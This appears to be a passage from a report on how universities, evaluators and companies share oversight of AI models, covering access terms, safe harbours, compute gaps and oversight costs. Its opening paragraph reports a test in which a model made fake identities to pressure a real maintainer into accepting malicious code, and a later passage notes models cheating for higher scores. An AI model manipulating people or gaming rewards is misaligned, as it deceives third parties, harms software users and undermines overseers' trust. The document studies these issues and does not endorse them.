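The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, depends less on a developer's money or goodwill than a non-profit does. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given it and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. In one of the institute's tests this year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has confirmed this and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed behaviour that is important to anyone who relies on the model, but it also involved a member of the public who had not agreed to take part, so testers need oversight as well.

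### What universities add

None of the outside evaluators that Anthropic names in its October announcement is a university. This matters because the specialist bodies work under different constraints and cannot do everything academics do.

The clearest difference is in publication. An academic study of a released model can include its questions, data and code, so that another group can repeat it or show that it was wrong. METR's November assessment required the public to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. Cotra argues that the evidence about risk should be public so that others need not depend on a judgement they cannot examine. But a closed model limits openness even for academics. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

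Universities also employ people from many more fields. METR concentrates on what models can do and whether people could lose control of them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover social harms too, such as addiction to AI or its role in self-harm. Judging those harms takes psychologists and doctors as well as engineers. Most universities have such experts, but deep access to a model would not give them records of how people use it.

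Academics can also avoid contracts with the companies they study. A professor who tests an open-weight model or a public chatbot needs nobody's permission to publish. But professors have less of this freedom when they get deeper access. To read Anthropic's internal reports, a professor would probably have to accept confidentiality terms much like METR's and lose some of the openness that distinguishes academic work, though tenure would still protect the professor's job.

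Many academics would find it hard to do METR's job. Few can leave their teaching for eleven weeks at short notice, and a company has good reason to prefer a team that has handled confidential material before. Academics may contribute more by developing the tests that evaluators use and by checking the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend a government-backed "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, and independent studies of how good the audits are. Universities would be well placed to do these studies.

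### The terms academics get

Most academics who want more access than the public gets apply to a company's researcher programme. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the published terms of 15 routes by which academic and non-profit researchers could get AI models or computing. Ten met the study's criteria on 19 September 2026. Companies ran six of these, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. A public agency ran one, and universities or consortia ran three.

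Most of the company programmes offer accounts on a paid service or credits for the API. These let researchers use a model more, but don't normally let them see more of how it works. Several of the programmes exist to help scientists use AI in chemistry or biology, not to help anyone examine the AI. The number of awards is therefore a poor measure of how much the programmes support oversight.

Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for universities and found only three across the ten programmes. Nine of the ten stated who could apply. The terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award:

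- Six programmes did not state how long access would last.
- Seven reported no measure of whether recipients used the access or what came of it.
- Between five and seven did not state who was responsible for how the award was used.
- Eight or nine did not clearly establish that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university.

The figures are ranges because Lavinda had an AI model classify the programmes twice, and the two passes often disagreed. They agreed completely on duration, but on the last item they agreed for only five of the ten programmes. That item also combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones. The first pass recorded one confirmed obstacle and the second recorded none, so the result indicates vague documents more than actual barriers.

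Oversight research could be harmed if researchers are not told how long their access to a model will last. A study that tracks a model's behaviour over a year, or repeats a test after each update, needs access for the whole period. A researcher who does not know when access will end may choose a shorter study.

Lavinda also describes an award of 25 seats to a research team at an American university. The university required staff to contact its technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so the researcher asked whether the team could use the award with public data. Eighteen days after the system opened a ticket, nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university had still not replied when the paper appeared.

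This single case, told by the researcher whose request went unanswered, shows that such a delay can happen but not how often it does, and the University of Maryland publishes clear instructions for the same kind of purchase. Still, 18 days includes about 13 working days, nearly two thirds of the time the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The company had already granted access, and the university was holding it up. Universities that want a larger role in oversight could fix such delays themselves at little cost.

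### Account bans and safe harbours

When researchers rely on public access, their good-faith tests for dangerous behaviour can look very much like the kinds of misuse that companies' terms of service forbid. The company may suspend the researcher's account or, in principle, take legal action. In early 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported that the image-generation company Midjourney had banned Southen while the two were investigating whether its product reproduced copyrighted film images.

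Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of suspension or legal action discourages some researchers from testing models or publishing their findings. In their view, company access programmes were not an adequate substitute because they admit too narrow a range of people, are underfunded and are not independent of the company's interests. They proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows agreed disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect such researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for them and by providing a proper appeal.

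The companies have partly done this. OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. The EU code goes further. Its signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they give access to after a model's release, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting users' data. They can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted, so a student with an ordinary account would not qualify.

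A broader promise has risks for companies and the public, since someone planning an attack could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "targeted" safe harbours for people who follow established good practice, designed so that nobody escapes liability for real harm. They were still asking policymakers and developers for this in January 2026, which suggests that existing protections are incomplete.

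### Access that a company can withdraw

The main objection to the access view is that a developer who grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove a supervisor for asking awkward questions. In reply to Amodei, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR has too few staff and is too close to the company.

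METR's disclosures support part of this criticism. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It deserves credit for publishing all this, and its critical findings show that it does not simply speak for the companies. But even an honest evaluator may have to drop a question because the company won't let it investigate.

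Developers reply that some secrecy is necessary. Anthropic argues that some of what its evaluators see could help malicious users and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that leaked notes on weaknesses in a safety filter would help an attacker, that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. But they think developers could control most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements.

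Those measures justify keeping sensitive material from the public, but they do not justify letting the developer alone decide what is sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but EconoTimes reports that the company decides what falls within them. An independent referee could make that decision instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Someone with power over the company would then see the evidence withheld from the public. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

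Voluntary disclosure to the public can shrink as well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, compute and the effects of models after release. The 2025 edition also changed its criteria and added companies, which may explain part of the fall.

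The EU's AI Act gives academics a route to model access that depends less on a developer's goodwill. It provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the European Commission on general-purpose models. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at European level. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. It can require the developer to give access for the evaluation through an API or other technical means, including source code.

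The experts cannot compel a company on their own, since the Commission decides whether to act on an alert. They must also be independent of AI providers, which could rule out many academics who have taken company money. They must keep what they learn through the panel confidential, so a professor who finds a serious fault in a company's records could report it to the Commission but might never be able to publish it.

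## Does the gap change which foundation-model questions academics study?

Publication records provide a first test of whether the compute gap steers academic research. If the gap pushes academics away from topics that need a lot of compute, they should write few papers on training foundation models from scratch and many on models that others have trained. But the same pattern would appear if academics thought useful research needed little compute, since they would then willingly leave large training runs to companies. Publication counts alone therefore can't show what academics would have studied with more hardware.

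### Who publishes on foundation models

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024 for terms such as "large language model". They found 5,889 papers on foundation models. Such papers rose from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. They also collected rejected and withdrawn papers from one of the conferences, ICLR, and surveyed 229 first authors about the resources used for 312 papers.

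Academics still study foundation models. The senior author worked at a university for 4,851 papers and at a company for 1,425. (These totals sum to more than 5,889, so they must include the rejected papers.) Counting by senior author hides some company involvement, since a professor's paper with five Google co-authors counts as academic. Even so, academics led about three quarters of these papers, while universities on their own built only one of the 95 notable models of 2025.

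Most of the research starts from a finished model. Hao and colleagues classed 36.1% of the papers as work on post-training and 48.7% as work on inference, a category that includes making a finished model more efficient, robust or safe. Only 13.3% dealt with pre-training, and their authors reported significantly more GPUs than other authors did. Researchers most often used Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, followed by closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. As with BERT, the models companies release partly determine what academics can study.

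These shares, like the earlier evidence from keywords in abstracts, fit the claim that academics avoid compute-heavy topics. But the 13.3% covers universities and companies together. If company authors published on pre-training as rarely as academics, a shortage of GPUs would not explain much. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their training methods secret, so the share may be low partly because they withhold their work, and not only because academics cannot afford such research.

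The funding data are relevant to the worry about dependence. Among roughly 1,000 papers that listed a type of funder, 85.5% had government money, 29.3% had company money and 10.3% had foundation money, with some overlap. Public funding also dominates computing research generally. But only about 15% of all the papers studied contained funding details, and authors may not list donated cloud credits as funding.

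### A median of four GPUs and a mean of 46

The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs and a mean of 46. A few papers that use very large clusters can raise the mean without changing the median. If nine papers use four GPUs each and a tenth uses 400, the median is 4 and the mean is 43.6.

The real distribution is even more lopsided. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 933. The average of the squared counts divided by the average count can never exceed the largest count, so at least one paper must have a recorded count of

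(933² + 46.4²) ÷ 46.4 ≈ 18,800 GPUs

About 1,000 papers contributed a count, so this one accounts for around 40% of the mean. Its count may describe a real cluster, or it may be an error by GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI language model that extracted the figures. Either way, the mean doesn't reflect ordinary research. The median is more useful, and it agrees with surveys in which academics typically had between one and eight GPUs.

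### Research that never reaches the data

GPT-4o mini found the number of GPUs in only about 16.5% of the papers. Hao and colleagues blame authors and conferences for poor reporting, but their own check suggests that the model also missed counts that were reported. Two researchers read the 312 papers from the survey and found a GPU count in 172, while the model found one in 116, about a third fewer.

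The published GPU counts are also often too low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with what the first author told them. The author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated in 65 cases (46%) and fewer in 21 (15%). The numbers matched in the other 54. Some respondents had run experiments they left out of the final paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one they used for most of their experiments.

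Better reporting would still leave out the projects that nobody carried out. Suppose 100 academic groups want to find out how the choice of training data affects a large model, but only five have the hardware. The other 95 drop the idea, and each publishes a study of Llama on four GPUs instead. The published record then contains 100 papers with a median of four GPUs and no sign that most of the groups wanted to study something else. This is a selection effect, in which the shortage determines which projects enter the data.

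The gap probably does change which questions academics study in some cases, though nobody knows how many. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, 57.4% of participants had been unable to run experiments for lack of compute, while 36.2% had no such problem. Fifteen participants, or 6.6%, had access to about 86% of all the GPUs. But a missing experiment may weaken a paper without changing its subject. In the Georgetown survey, more researchers had revised a project for lack of compute than had turned one down.

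### Do companies publish with more compute?

Hao and colleagues give conflicting answers. In the abstract they report no strong correlation between computing resources and whether researchers worked in academia or industry, but in the results they describe "industry's dominance in the high-TFLOP range". TFLOP is their measure of the combined speed of a project's chips.

Both statements could be true. GPU counts, like the GPU-hours in the Georgetown survey, ignore chip speed, so companies with about as many GPUs as universities may have much faster hardware. The typical university paper and the typical company paper may also use similar machines even if companies own nearly all of the largest clusters. But someone who read only the abstract would miss the gap in access to the largest clusters, which matters most for research on frontier models.

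Hao and colleagues' claim that more GPU power makes publication at a top venue more likely is harder to defend. They associate greater GPU access with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, although only ICLR released its rejected papers. Those papers had fewer GPUs on average, but they themselves call the distributions for accepted and rejected papers "very similar", and a few very large clusters can easily shift an average. Their data support at most a weak association at one conference.

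Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, give a clearer answer for natural language processing. They examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences in the field between 2020 and 2025, and tested their extraction method on 400 papers that people had read. They found both the type and the number of GPUs in 38.5% of the papers, and in about half of those from 2025. For each paper, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's peak speed and kept the largest result. The median in 2025 was 1,248 teraFLOP per second, equal to the combined peak speed of four A100s.

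Papers with industry authors had 84.8% more GPU capacity than other papers from the same year, conference and topic. Industry authors were about as likely as other authors to report their hardware, so reporting probably does not explain the difference. As with the NeurIPS papers of 2021, the difference is tiny compared with the gap between whole organisations.

Comparing papers within the same topic can't show whether the gap affects which topics academics choose. If companies choose compute-heavy topics more often than academics do, controlling for topic removes that difference. Chen and colleagues found the highest capacities in research on AI agents, code models and language modelling, and much lower ones in older subjects such as syntax and sentiment analysis. They used topic only to make papers comparable, so their result doesn't show whether a shortage of GPUs led anyone to move from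 the first group of subjects to the second.

GPU counts also miss researchers who pay to use a company's model through an API. Their studies may depend on thousands of chips in the company's data centre without using any at the university. Chen and colleagues warn that this dependence is largely invisible in their data.

Their findings on influence support the view that good work needs little hardware. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity accounted for 84–90% of total capacity each year but only 27–32% of citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year, and capacity explained almost none of the variation in rank. This agrees with Barnett's finding that many influential innovations needed only a few GPUs.

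### How companies and universities divide safety research

The gap might also affect which risks researchers examine. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues drew their 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

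Counted this way, the six universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the five companies, but the companies received far more citations for each one:

companies: 119,845 citations ÷ 1,527 papers ≈ 78

universities: 78,858 citations ÷ 3,578 papers ≈ 22

A few famous laboratories account for much of the difference. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper, while Microsoft averaged 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. The data omit the roughly 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper, which alone would raise the average across companies to 87. Using the smaller, adjusted paper totals in Strauss and colleagues' appendix would barely change the ratio between the two groups.

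Citations are a poor measure of oversight. Researchers cite a paper because they use its method, compare their results with it or want to mention it. Thousands of people can build on and cite OpenAI's training techniques without checking anything the company does. An audit that leads a company to fix a biased product may attract few citations, because the fault is gone and later researchers have little to build on. The citation figures show that company research has great influence within the field, but not who examines AI systems more thoroughly.

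The choice of topics is more relevant to oversight. Companies devoted about 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities, but their focus on pre-release work left research on ethics and bias mostly to academics.

Neither group wrote much about high-stakes risks in actual use. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight such areas and found about 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or 6% and 4% of each group's output:

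| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Accuracy is the exception, since companies wrote almost as many papers on it as the universities did, despite a much smaller total output. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company gains more from solving that problem than from publishing evidence that its product manipulates people or spreads misinformation. The pattern fits the argument that companies test most carefully for the faults that hurt sales.

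The percentages are rough because the search words were crude. The medical words included "hospital" and "clinician", but the search could still have missed a paper about patients. The words for behaviour included "reward hacking", which often happens during training rather than in use. The six universities are among the best known in the United States, and others may have different priorities.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It describes companies as focusing more on applications and deployment, and universities more on efficiency, robustness and theory. However, a paper on how to deploy a medical chatbot may not study the harm the chatbot does to patients. The description is also based on broad patterns in topics, not on a test of what caused them.

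### Missing data on how people use AI

A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the universities' 6%. A researcher needs only an ordinary account and some volunteers to test whether a chatbot persuades people or gives poor medical advice. If scarcity pushed academics towards topics that need few GPUs, it should have increased research on these risks.

Strauss and colleagues put more weight on usage data, meaning records of conversations, errors, safety incidents and the time people spend with a product. To study medical advice, for example, an academic can write 500 questions and ask doctors to grade the model's answers. The academic then learns how the model handles those questions, but not how many users ask about chest pain, how the advice changes over a long conversation, or whether people follow it. With the company's logs, the academic could find out the first two and get some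 evidence on the third.

Many people also use a model through another company's product, which may have its own instructions and safety filters. Even the developer may know little about what happens there. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy, covered the company's own app but not its business customers. Academics have even less information, relying on incidents that reach the press and on public collections such as WildChat, which contains a million ChatGPT conversations but soon goes out of date.

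Usage data alone would not close the gap, though. The companies have the data and the compute, yet only 4% of their papers dealt with these risks. The companies may do more research than they publish. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed logs could become evidence in a lawsuit, and they suggest several levels of access. Approved academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

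More recent evidence suggests that research on deployed systems remains rare. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers, at 6.0% in 2025. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of the ethics papers. Audits were about as rare, at 0.4% of safety papers and 4.9% of ethics papers.

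Silva and Oduro argue that the field's narrow idea of safety leaves out racism and other harms that people already suffer. They do not separate universities from companies. They also deliberately defined safety narrowly, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category, so part of the contrast between safety and ethics papers comes from the definitions. The low share for ethics papers is more informative, because that field has a long tradition of studying products in use and still seldom draws on evidence from them.

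Their data also suggest that access to models influences which topics researchers choose. The largest group of safety papers, 761 of 2,182, was about interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Academics can do this with open-weight models. Only 11 papers were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities. Developers give specialist evaluators early access to models for this kind of work. But these evaluators often publish in reports rather than at conferences, so the count understates the amount of testing.

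Economics offers better evidence that access to confidential data can change what academics study. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* examines the gradual opening of secure centres across the United States where researchers can use confidential government records. Access helped economists publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. It also encouraged nearby researchers who did not use the records to take up related topics. Access to records of AI use might have a similar effect. However, a government agency can decide to open its own files, whereas AI companies would have to agree to share theirs or be required to by law.

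### Designs that could isolate the effect of compute

The studies of AI papers compare academics who differ in many ways besides their hardware. A professor with a large cluster probably also has more students, better-known colleagues and more money. To learn whether compute changes which questions academics study, researchers need cases where access to compute doesn't depend on those advantages.

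A grant programme for GPU time could help test whether the compute gap changes what academics study. Suppose reviewers score 500 applications and the programme funds the top 100. The applicants ranked 95th and 105th are probably very similar, but only one gets the GPUs. If the narrow winners go on to study larger models or test more company systems than those who narrowly missed, the GPUs are the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The applications would also record what each researcher wanted to study before anyone knew who had won, making it possible to identify projects abandoned for lack of compute.

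One problem with this design is that unsuccessful applicants may find GPUs elsewhere, which would shrink the difference between the groups. In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) used a similar comparison for large European research grants and found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of winners' publications. Researchers must also follow every applicant, including those who never reapply. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, an earlier analysis seemed to show that people whose first application failed later did better than those who succeeded at once. This was probably because unsuccessful applicants tended to reapply only if their research had gone well in the meantime.

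In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) isolated the effect of compute in a different way, by studying XSEDE, a programme that gave American researchers time on supercomputers until 2022. Reviewers first recommended how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. The programme then used a formula to cut the recommendations to fit the supply, so two projects with the same recommendation could receive different amounts if one had applied in a busier quarter. The formula also favoured projects with NSF funding, so Boudou and McKeon adjusted for that.

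Across 711 projects, receiving 10 percentage points more of the recommended time was associated with about 15% more papers. Researchers with more time also chose newer and less popular topics, including some they had not studied before. Their papers appeared in journals of similar quality but received fewer citations, perhaps because fewer people worked on those topics. This is another reason not to judge the value of compute by citations.

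The result supports the claim that scarcity narrows research, and is evidence against the idea that it makes people more original. But the most common fields in the sample were materials research and biophysics, and supercomputer simulations differ from research on language models. Projects with no recorded papers also dropped out of the sample, though the amount of computing time did not predict which projects had none.

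Historical evidence also suggests that access to computing affects what academics study. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, traced the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1969. Similar universities often got their first computers years apart, and some subjects had relied on hand calculation much more than others. After a computer arrived, research shifted towards simulation and new methods and away from observation and data analysis. Over ten years, publications in the physical sciences grew about 15% more in the subfields that needed the most calculation than in those that needed little. Scientists had often known how to approach the problems in these subfields but could not carry out the calculations.

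Getting a first computer is a much bigger change than getting a few more GPUs, and the effects of extra computing power vary by field. In *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014) found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry and physics, but not in computer science. The study predates foundation models, so the result for computer science may be different now.

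A trial of the gap's effect on oversight would have to test access to data as well as compute. A funder could randomly assign equally good applicants to receive GPU time, usage records from an AI company, both or neither. If the groups with usage records started to study harm to real users while the group with only GPU time did not, lack of data would be the more important obstacle. At least one company would have to supply the records without choosing who received them.

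## Which oversight tasks need large amounts of compute?

How much the compute gap limits academic oversight depends on the task. Asking a chatbot ten thousand questions costs a few hundred dollars, while training two small language models for a fair comparison can occupy a laboratory's GPUs for three months. The table assumes a typical university group with one to eight GPUs and a modest research grant, and its staffing entries are rough estimates. Costs generally rise over the first six rows, although a small fine-tuning experiment can be very cheap. In the last two rows, the main obstacle is access.

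| Task | Compute | Access | Staff | Can a typical group do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning a released model | $160–640 for 10,000 short answers | A paid account | One researcher for weeks, plus markers | Yes |
| Testing it as an agent on long tasks | $2,400–66,000 for 2,500 runs | A paid account, and approval for some dangerous topics | Several people for months | Yes, but not for every new model |
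| Examining the internals of an open-weight model | Two 80 GB GPUs for 70 billion parameters, 18 for 2.8 trillion | Downloadable weights | One to three specialists for months | Yes, except for the largest models |
| Controlled fine-tuning | One GPU for an hour or two per run | Weights, or a company's fine-tuning service | One to three people for weeks or months | Yes |
| Controlled pre-training | Four A100s for three months, for two models of a billion parameters | Public data and code | A small team for months | Only with small models |
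| Studying large-scale reinforcement learning | Perhaps $500,000 per run | Weights and many training tasks | A team with specialist engineers | No |
| Monitoring deployed systems | About $4,500 to classify a million conversations | The company's usage records | Researchers, plus privacy and legal staff | Rarely, for lack of records |
| Testing unreleased models | Little, if the company runs the model | The company's invitation | A team available at short notice | Only if invited |

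### Questioning a released model

Companies charge for use by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, one of its cheaper models.

Suppose a group asks 10,000 questions and each exchange takes 2,000 tokens. That is 20 million tokens, or $100 at a flat $5 per million. The real bill depends on how much of the text the model writes. With 500 tokens of question and 1,500 of answer, it would be

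Fable 5.2: 5 million × $8 per million + 15 million × $40 per million = $640

GPT-6 Sol: 5 million × $2 per million + 15 million × $10 per million = $160

A model that reasons at length before answering costs more to run. If Fable 5.2 wrote 15,000 tokens per question, the bill would be about $6,000. Grading the answers may still cost more than producing them, since a doctor who spends five minutes on each of 10,000 answers needs 833 hours.

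The exception is testing for rare behaviour, which is expensive. Catching an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts. At the Fable 5.2 prices and answer length above, that costs $1,920 for one question and $192,000 for a hundred.

Safeguards can also change what a test measures. In most Claude applications, when Anthropic's biology or cybersecurity filters flag a question, an older, less capable model answers it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a competing Chinese system, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 fell back in this way on 35% of the tasks in one long coding benchmark. A tester who did not check which model had answered could seriously underestimate Fable. Anyone can buy access to the model, but some tests of dangerous abilities also need Anthropic's approval. Security and life sciences researchers can apply to the company for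 adjusted safeguards.

### Testing a model as an agent

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step it rereads the history of the task, so it reads far more than it writes. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model read a total of 28.3 billion tokens across nine benchmarks and wrote 275 million, about 1% as many.

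Suppose a group sets 500 tasks and runs each five times, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. At 2 million tokens per run, the test uses 5 billion tokens, or $25,000 at $5 per million. The actual cost depends mostly on caching, a discount for text that the model has recently read. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens instead of $8. If 1% of the tokens are output, Fable 5.2 would cost

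with no caching: 4,950 million × $8 per million + 50 million × $40 per million = $41,600

with 90% of the input cached: $891 + $3,960 + $2,000 ≈ $6,900

before any charge for storing text in the cache.

Measured costs vary just as widely across models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in October that Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $10.04 per task at its highest effort setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.96. At those rates, 2,500 runs would cost about $25,000 with Opus 5.5 and $2,400 with Terra. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, or about $66,000 for the same number of runs. These averages include short questions, so a test made up only of long tasks could cost more.

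A group can save money by testing a model only at a lower effort setting, but it might then wrongly report that the model cannot do certain things. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost a tenth as much per task and scored 35 instead of 58.

A university group with a grant can afford one such test. Testing five models four times a year at $25,000 each would cost $500,000, which few groups could pay. Smaller tests are still useful. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs three times for each model, has 132 tasks. At Opus 5.5's average cost, that is about $4,000. Labour may be harder to find. If writing and checking a task takes a day, 500 tasks would take one person about two working years.

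### Examining the internals of an open-weight model

Researchers must load a model's weights into GPU memory to study its internal activity. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 GB, so it needs at least two 80 GB GPUs. Two GPUs leave 20 GB for the internal activity, which is enough for short texts.

The largest current open-weight model appears to be Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The same sum gives

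at two bytes per parameter: 5,600 GB ÷ 80 GB = 70 GPUs

at four bits per parameter: 1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5, so 18 GPUs

Four bits per weight is a reasonable basis for the estimate because Moonshot trained the base model, K3, to work with four-bit weights, so storing it that way does not degrade it. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, which limits the arithmetic, but it may use a different subset for the next token, so the machine must hold all of them in memory.

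Eighteen GPUs are more than most academics have, but a small part of Harvard's cluster. Compression can reduce the number further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of K3 at 2.5 bits per parameter, so it runs on one machine with eight H200s. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, renting that machine for a month would cost about $17,000. But heavy compression changes the weights, so an oddity in the compressed model may not exist in the original.

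Saving a model's internal activity also takes a lot of storage. K3 has 93 layers, each of which outputs 7,168 numbers per token. Saving them all at two bytes each takes 1.3 MB per token, or about 1.3 TB for a million tokens, which is nearly as much as the weights. Researchers usually save only a few layers or study a smaller model.

### Fine-tuning, pre-training and reinforcement learning

Researchers who fine-tune a model can save memory by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones, called an adapter. A model with 32 billion parameters then fits on one 80 GB GPU. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 6,000 examples of 500 tokens need at most

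6 × 32 billion × 3 million ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP

which an A100 at 40% of its peak completes in under 80 minutes. A typical group can run dozens of such experiments. Adjusting every weight is much more demanding, because common methods need about 16 bytes per parameter during training. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would be about 45 TB, or 560 GPUs of 80 GB.

Pre-training experiments need far more compute. Four A100s running at 40% of peak throughput would take about 88 days to complete two training runs the size of Pythia-1B, which is enough for one controlled comparison.

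The compute needed for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model generates much of the text it learns from, but a small experiment is feasible. A model with seven billion parameters that makes 500,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each generates a billion tokens. At two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the total is 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 31 hours on four A100s at 40% of peak. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, so several days is more realistic.

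Developers train larger models on longer tasks. A million attempts of 50,000 tokens each produce 50 billion tokens, which would cost $500,000 at GPT-6 Sol's output price. A company with its own chips pays less than the retail price, but the estimate leaves out the cost of training updates, failed runs and the engineers who build the tasks.

Outsiders have good reason to study the reinforcement learning stage. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a main cause of recent gains in ability and of models that cheat to get a higher score. These are the problems that a university is least able to reproduce at full scale.

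Open weights partly get around this limit. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 further large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, according to a Chinese news report, *Moonshot AI Opens the Weights of the 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Wen Zhou, 2026). Both models are public, so academics with enough computer memory can compare behaviour before and after a training run they could never afford. They can't be sure that the reinforcement learning caused any difference they find, because Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers and academics can't rerun the training with only one factor changed.

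### Monitoring deployed systems

If a company supplied a million conversations of 2,000 tokens each, GPT-6 Sol could read them for $4,000 and write a 50-token verdict on each for another $500. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in such a sample. A university would not need a computing cluster for this work, but it would still need people to check the verdicts, protect users' privacy and obtain ethical approval. It would also need access to the conversations, which universities rarely get.

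Academics who lack usage records can track a product from outside by repeating a fixed test. Asking Fable 5.2 the same thousand short questions every week would cost about $3,300 a year and might show that an update had made its medical advice worse.

Monitoring every conversation as it happens takes much more compute, because the amount needed grows with the number of users. That is a job for the developer, and outsiders can check how well the monitoring works by reviewing a sample of its decisions.

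### Do findings on small or open models hold for frontier models?

Academics can prompt any released model, but for experiments on internals and training they usually have to use smaller or open models. The findings may not apply to the most capable models.

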